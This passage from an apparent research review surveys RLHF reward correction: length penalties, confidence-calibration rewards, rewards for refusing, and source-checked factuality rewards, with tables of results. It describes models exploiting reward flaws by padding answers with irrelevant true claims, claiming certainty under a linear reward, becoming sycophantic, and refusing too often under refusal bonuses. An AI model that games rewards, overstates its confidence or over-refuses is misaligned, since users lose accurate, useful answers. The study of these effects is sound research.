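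A reward model also becomes less accurate as training moves the language model away from the answers the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests a remedy in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions in place of text. The researchers retrained the reward model to be accurate near the trained model's current behaviour. Three rounds of this came close to the best possible result, while ordinary PPO stalled.

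### Where better reward models improved accuracy

Reward model quality still matters. In the best-of-64 test on mathematics, all five reward models selected from the same solutions, written by a language model with 1 billion parameters. DeBERTa's selections were right 32.8% of the time before any repair, while the four newer models' selections were right 65.8 to 71.9% of the time. Replacing DeBERTa with a newer model improved correctness far more than removing the length bias from either.

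Giving a reward model more information can also help. In Chandna and colleagues' repaired reading experiment, accuracy rose with the reward once both models had access to the whole story. But a capable reward model won't necessarily counteract users' preferences. The Claude reward model in *Who's in Charge?* barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

The gains are clearest on questions whose answers someone can check. Rufus-Air's developers use their reward model for open-ended requests because no automatic checker exists for them. The lack of a checker also makes it much harder to tell whether a higher reward on these requests means a more reliable answer.

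## Correcting the reward

A developer who finds a bias in a reward can subtract a penalty for it or tie the reward to something checkable, such as a known answer or a web page. Penalties are easier to add, but penalizing one bias can make something else worse.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that led RewardBench 2. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To discourage long answers, they changed the reward to

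reward − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They trained four models with different random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then asked each model 1,000 trivia questions and had it state the probability that each answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
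| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy alone, but the models became less accurate on open questions and more confident. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes, which were statistically significant at λ = 8 and borderline at λ = 4. Results varied a lot across the four seeds, and the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

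Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they started, so training on this reward model did not cause the drift by itself. This is a little surprising, because the reward model strongly prefers answers without hedges. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedges take up words, so a penalty on length further rewards dropping them. Training lasted only 600 steps, and a longer run without the penalty might also have raised confidence.

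The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Average confidence rose by only 4, although the paper describes the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward for sounding confident drove the change. They also didn't check whether the penalised models refused more questions, which would lower accuracy too, though they think this unlikely. The experiment used only one starting model, one reward model and one training dataset.

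### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a penalty by what happens to the true reward and whether any other bias changes.

| | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| True reward stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

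A length penalty overcorrects if it removes useful detail along with the padding. The experiment above is an example of harmful substitution if the true reward is accuracy on open questions.

Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 apply a reward model to a fixed set of answers. The paper proves that no score calculated from such a set can distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in it. The proof keeps the test set, the original reward and the corrected reward the same, and changes only the starting model.

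Suppose each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, each with a variance of 1. The original reward adds up all three, the corrected reward leaves out length, and the true reward is quality alone. If the three traits follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, the exact RLHF solution shifts the average of each trait by β times the sum of its covariances with everything in the reward. Leaving out length therefore has these effects:

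change in confidence = −β · Cov(length, confidence)

change in quality = −β · Cov(length, quality)

The table shows four starting models at β = 1.

| Longer answers from the starting model are | Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Worse and less confident | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
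| Slightly better and less confident | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| Better | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set is the same in all four cases, so every score calculated from it is the same too. In the paper's own version, longer answers are more confident in the two middle cases, so the correction lowers confidence. This still counts as a bias changing under the paper's definition, which covers any change in another bias, even a welcome one.

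The proof depends on the test answers not coming from the starting model. If they did, a developer could weight each one by exp(β · r), as in the earlier formula for endorsement, to estimate the effect of training. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

### Testing the optimised model's answers

The paper's main recommendation is to optimise a model against the corrected reward, using best-of-N or a short training run, and compare its answers with those of a model optimised against the original reward. Developers should measure the true reward and whichever of length, stated confidence and sycophancy they were trying to fix. They should repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

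A second theorem shows that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and covers only the biases the developer tracks. The developer also needs a measure of true reward that doesn't share the reward model's flaws.

Two further checks help to explain a bad result. The first is to report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, because halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training as much as halving β would. The second is to try weaker versions of the penalty. If one of them improves the true reward, the original penalty was too strong, and if none does, the penalty is probably removing something useful.

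Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a published correction that estimates how much of a reward is due to length and subtracts it. They applied it to five reward models, each choosing among 64 answers per prompt. Across all answers to a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On school mathematics, the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's selections from 71.5% to 67.9%. Deleting a length direction from the activations, as described in the last section, worked better on the general requests, where an automated judge preferred the resulting selections for four of the five reward models.

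The paper also reviews 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training. With five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five it fell only in the new tests. Another 12 reported better results from the optimised model but didn't track enough other biases to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 never measured whether the optimised model improved. None of the 30 measured the optimised model's confidence.

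Sycophancy may also be linked to length. The researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement, although in the training experiment there was no significant change in how often models abandoned an answer when the user pushed back. This link is also a reason to check answer length after applying the agreement penalty described earlier.

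### Rewarding suitable confidence

Some methods reward a model for stating a confidence that matches the quality of its answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed why ordinary rewards don't do this. They added a random confidence score to the end of existing answers and found that reward models consistently gave higher rewards when the score was high, even for answers that people had rejected.

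They tried two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence. It learns to prefer high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers that people rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

new reward = r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose r̄ is 1. If an answer has a reward of 3, its corrected reward is 4.6 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 when it states 10%. If the answer has a reward of −1, the corrected reward is −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%.

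Both methods treat a high reward or a rater's choice as a sign that the answer is good, so neither requires the work of collecting correct answers. But if raters find a wrong answer convincing, the model will learn to be confident in it.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B, which reasoned step by step on TruthfulQA. Automated judges scored the two helpfulness tests, MT-Bench (out of 10) and Arena-Hard (out of 100).

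| | TruthfulQA accuracy | ECE | AUC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 41.7% | 0.444 | 0.575 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary PPO | 41.1% | 0.473 | 0.585 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO-M | 43.7% | 0.428 | 0.567 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 46.8% | 0.329 | 0.519 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

Ordinary PPO raised judged helpfulness, left accuracy about the same and worsened calibration. Both corrections kept most of the gain in helpfulness while improving accuracy and calibration. However, when the model was prompted to answer without reasoning first, ordinary PPO also improved accuracy and calibration on TruthfulQA.

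PPO-C's AUC is barely above chance, so its stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Its lower calibration error probably came from lower confidence overall. Leng and colleagues write that both methods consistently raised AUC, but on this test both lowered it.

Another weakness of the PPO-C formula is that the reward is linear in s, so the best choice of s is always 0% or 100%. If an answer is even slightly more likely to score above average than below it, by similar amounts, the model earns the highest expected reward by claiming to be certain.

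### Why honest confidence earns the most

A Brier score avoids this weakness by squaring the error in the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from an ordinary reward for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right.

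| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If p is the true chance of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right, so honesty gets the highest reward. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

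Some scoring rules that reward honesty lack this second property. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that gave an answer with a 60% chance of being right and stated 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average. It could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score has the property because its penalty is limited.

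Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. They also tested it on six datasets it hadn't trained on.

| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | AUC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
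| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier score greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Unlike PPO-C, it also raised AUC, so the model became better at identifying doubtful answers. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, where the model was still poorly calibrated (ECE 0.21). In a second experiment, on mathematics, adding a short fine-tuning stage gave the best calibration but significantly lowered accuracy on other subjects. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence that the model expresses while reasoning.

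Damani and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, but not how people rated the answers or whether people trusted them appropriately. Steyvers and colleagues found that people are better at judging answers when the wording matches the model's confidence. This suggests that the training could help users, but only if the chatbot communicates its confidence.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A reward can also make refusing better than guessing. If a refusal and a wrong answer both score −1, a model loses nothing by guessing, and *TruthRL* found that training with this reward quickly cut refusals to nearly zero. Refusals persisted when they scored 0 instead.

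The scores determine how confident a model must be for answering to score higher on average than refusing. With +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, the chance of being right must be above one half. KnowRL, a method that gives 2, 1 and −1 respectively, raises the threshold to two thirds, because the average score for answering, 2p − (1 − p), exceeds the 1 given for refusing only when p, the chance of being right, is above 2/3.

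*KARL* (2026) describes how such rewards can cause too many refusals. For a hard question, a group of sampled responses often contains only wrong answers and refusals. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so even a tiny bonus for refusing makes refusals more common. Once the model refuses every time, all its scores are equal and it learns nothing more from the question.

A model that learns to refuse appropriately may still be rated lower. Nahar and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers.

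### Checking claims against sources

For long answers, developers can have a language model split the answer into claims and search for evidence on each. The simplest reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports. But an answer with one safe fact gets a perfect score, while an informative answer with 50 facts almost certainly contains a mistake and so scores lower.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this:

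reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The extra 1 in the first term favours detail, because one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while 20 out of 20 scores 0.95. The second term rewards detail directly, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

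The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six tests. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
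| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest share of supported claims had the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details and gave a long, accurate account of immigration law instead. Adding the relevance term fixed most of this problem. But a language model rates relevance, so the term can bring back some of the biases that source checking was meant to avoid.

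A simpler reward gives an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with several alternatives on Qwen3-8B. In the table, VeriScore is the share of claims that the sources support. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use automated judges to approximate people's preferences.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
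|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO on the more factual answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Rating by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| No contradictions (1 or 0) | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

This is the clearest comparison of truthfulness and judged helpfulness in the same models. Training on a language model's ratings slightly increased false claims in long answers. Using VeriScore as the reward reduced false claims but also lowered the judges' scores. The all-or-nothing reward reduced false claims further and left the judges' scores almost unchanged.

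An all-or-nothing reward still favours saying less. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has no errors 35% of the time, and one with two claims has none 81% of the time. Dropping the least certain claims helps most. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions about obscure facts, the model refused 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy when it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

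The KL penalty keeps this from going too far. In one test with β = 1,000 (as defined in the earlier formulas), the model wrote very short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. Reducing β to about 333 prevented both problems. The researchers also planned to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which may have helped keep the judges' scores stable. Another weakness is that an invented detail passes if no retrieved page contradicts it.

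Other rewards specify what a good answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) list the key points each answer should cover. They found that strict rewards for supported claims reduced coverage, while rewards for coverage alone left claims less well supported. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards coverage and accuracy. It uses a prepared checklist of facts and a separate model that estimates whether claims are true, so it needs no web search during training.

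### Independent tests of factuality training

These gains may be hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) repeated five methods, including KnowRL and the three-part reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and none fully matched its published results. When the researchers trained the same Llama model with each method and tested them all in the same way, only two improvements were significant. The three-part reward produced a very small one, and the other arose because another method had taught the model to give one-word answers.

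The test of the three-part reward was much weaker than the original, with a tenth of the training and a single run. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% in the original set-up, but this is weak evidence of what full training would do. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 41.6% for the untrained model to 23.1% for the trained one, partly because the trained model declined to answer more often. Most of that drop had already occurred after fine-tuning, before the factuality reward was used.

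Amatya and colleagues also report that 36% of this model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and that its reward rose with the number of such claims. The reward can therefore be exploited, but it may not have caused the problem, because the other methods that produced long answers had rates at least as high.

Another of the five, FLAME, ranks answers to factual questions by their share of supported claims. The team reproduced its improvement on biographies, but not the finding that it preserves helpfulness. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. The original reward models and judge were unavailable, so the team used substitutes, which may explain some of the difference.

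The results also depend on how claims are checked. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Using it as a reward would therefore often penalize true claims. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, a larger change than any training method produced.

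The all-or-nothing contradiction reward was not among the five methods, so its results still lack an independent test.

### What each remedy needs

Which remedy a developer can use depends on the information available. The table also separates effects on trustworthiness from effects on ratings.

| Remedy | What it needs | Effect on trustworthiness | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | A token count | Accuracy and calibration fell | Not measured |
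| PPO-M and PPO-C | Preference data or a reward model, and stated confidence | Calibration improved on most tests | Automated judges' scores mostly held up |
| Brier score | Known answers | Calibration improved and accuracy held up | Not measured |
| Source checking | Reliable documents and an accurate checker | False claims fell in the original studies | Automated judges' scores held up with some rewards and fell with others |
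| Hindsight simulation | Outcomes, observed or simulated | Buyers made better purchases | People's ratings were equal at first and higher after the outcome |

Penalties suit biases that a program can detect, but their effects on everything else need testing. A Brier score is a better choice when the answers are known, because it doesn't rely on raters to recognise them. It can't be applied directly to advice, which may have no right answer to score. Source checking covers a much wider range of factual questions, but it doesn't show whether a true answer is useful to the person who asked. Rewards based on outcomes can measure usefulness, provided someone can observe the outcome or predict it well.

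Of the remedies, the contradiction reward and hindsight simulation have the strongest evidence of narrowing the divergence. People rated the trained models' answers only in the hindsight study. Models trained with the contradiction reward kept their scores from automated judges, which may not react as people would to a chatbot that says "I don't know" to half of their questions.
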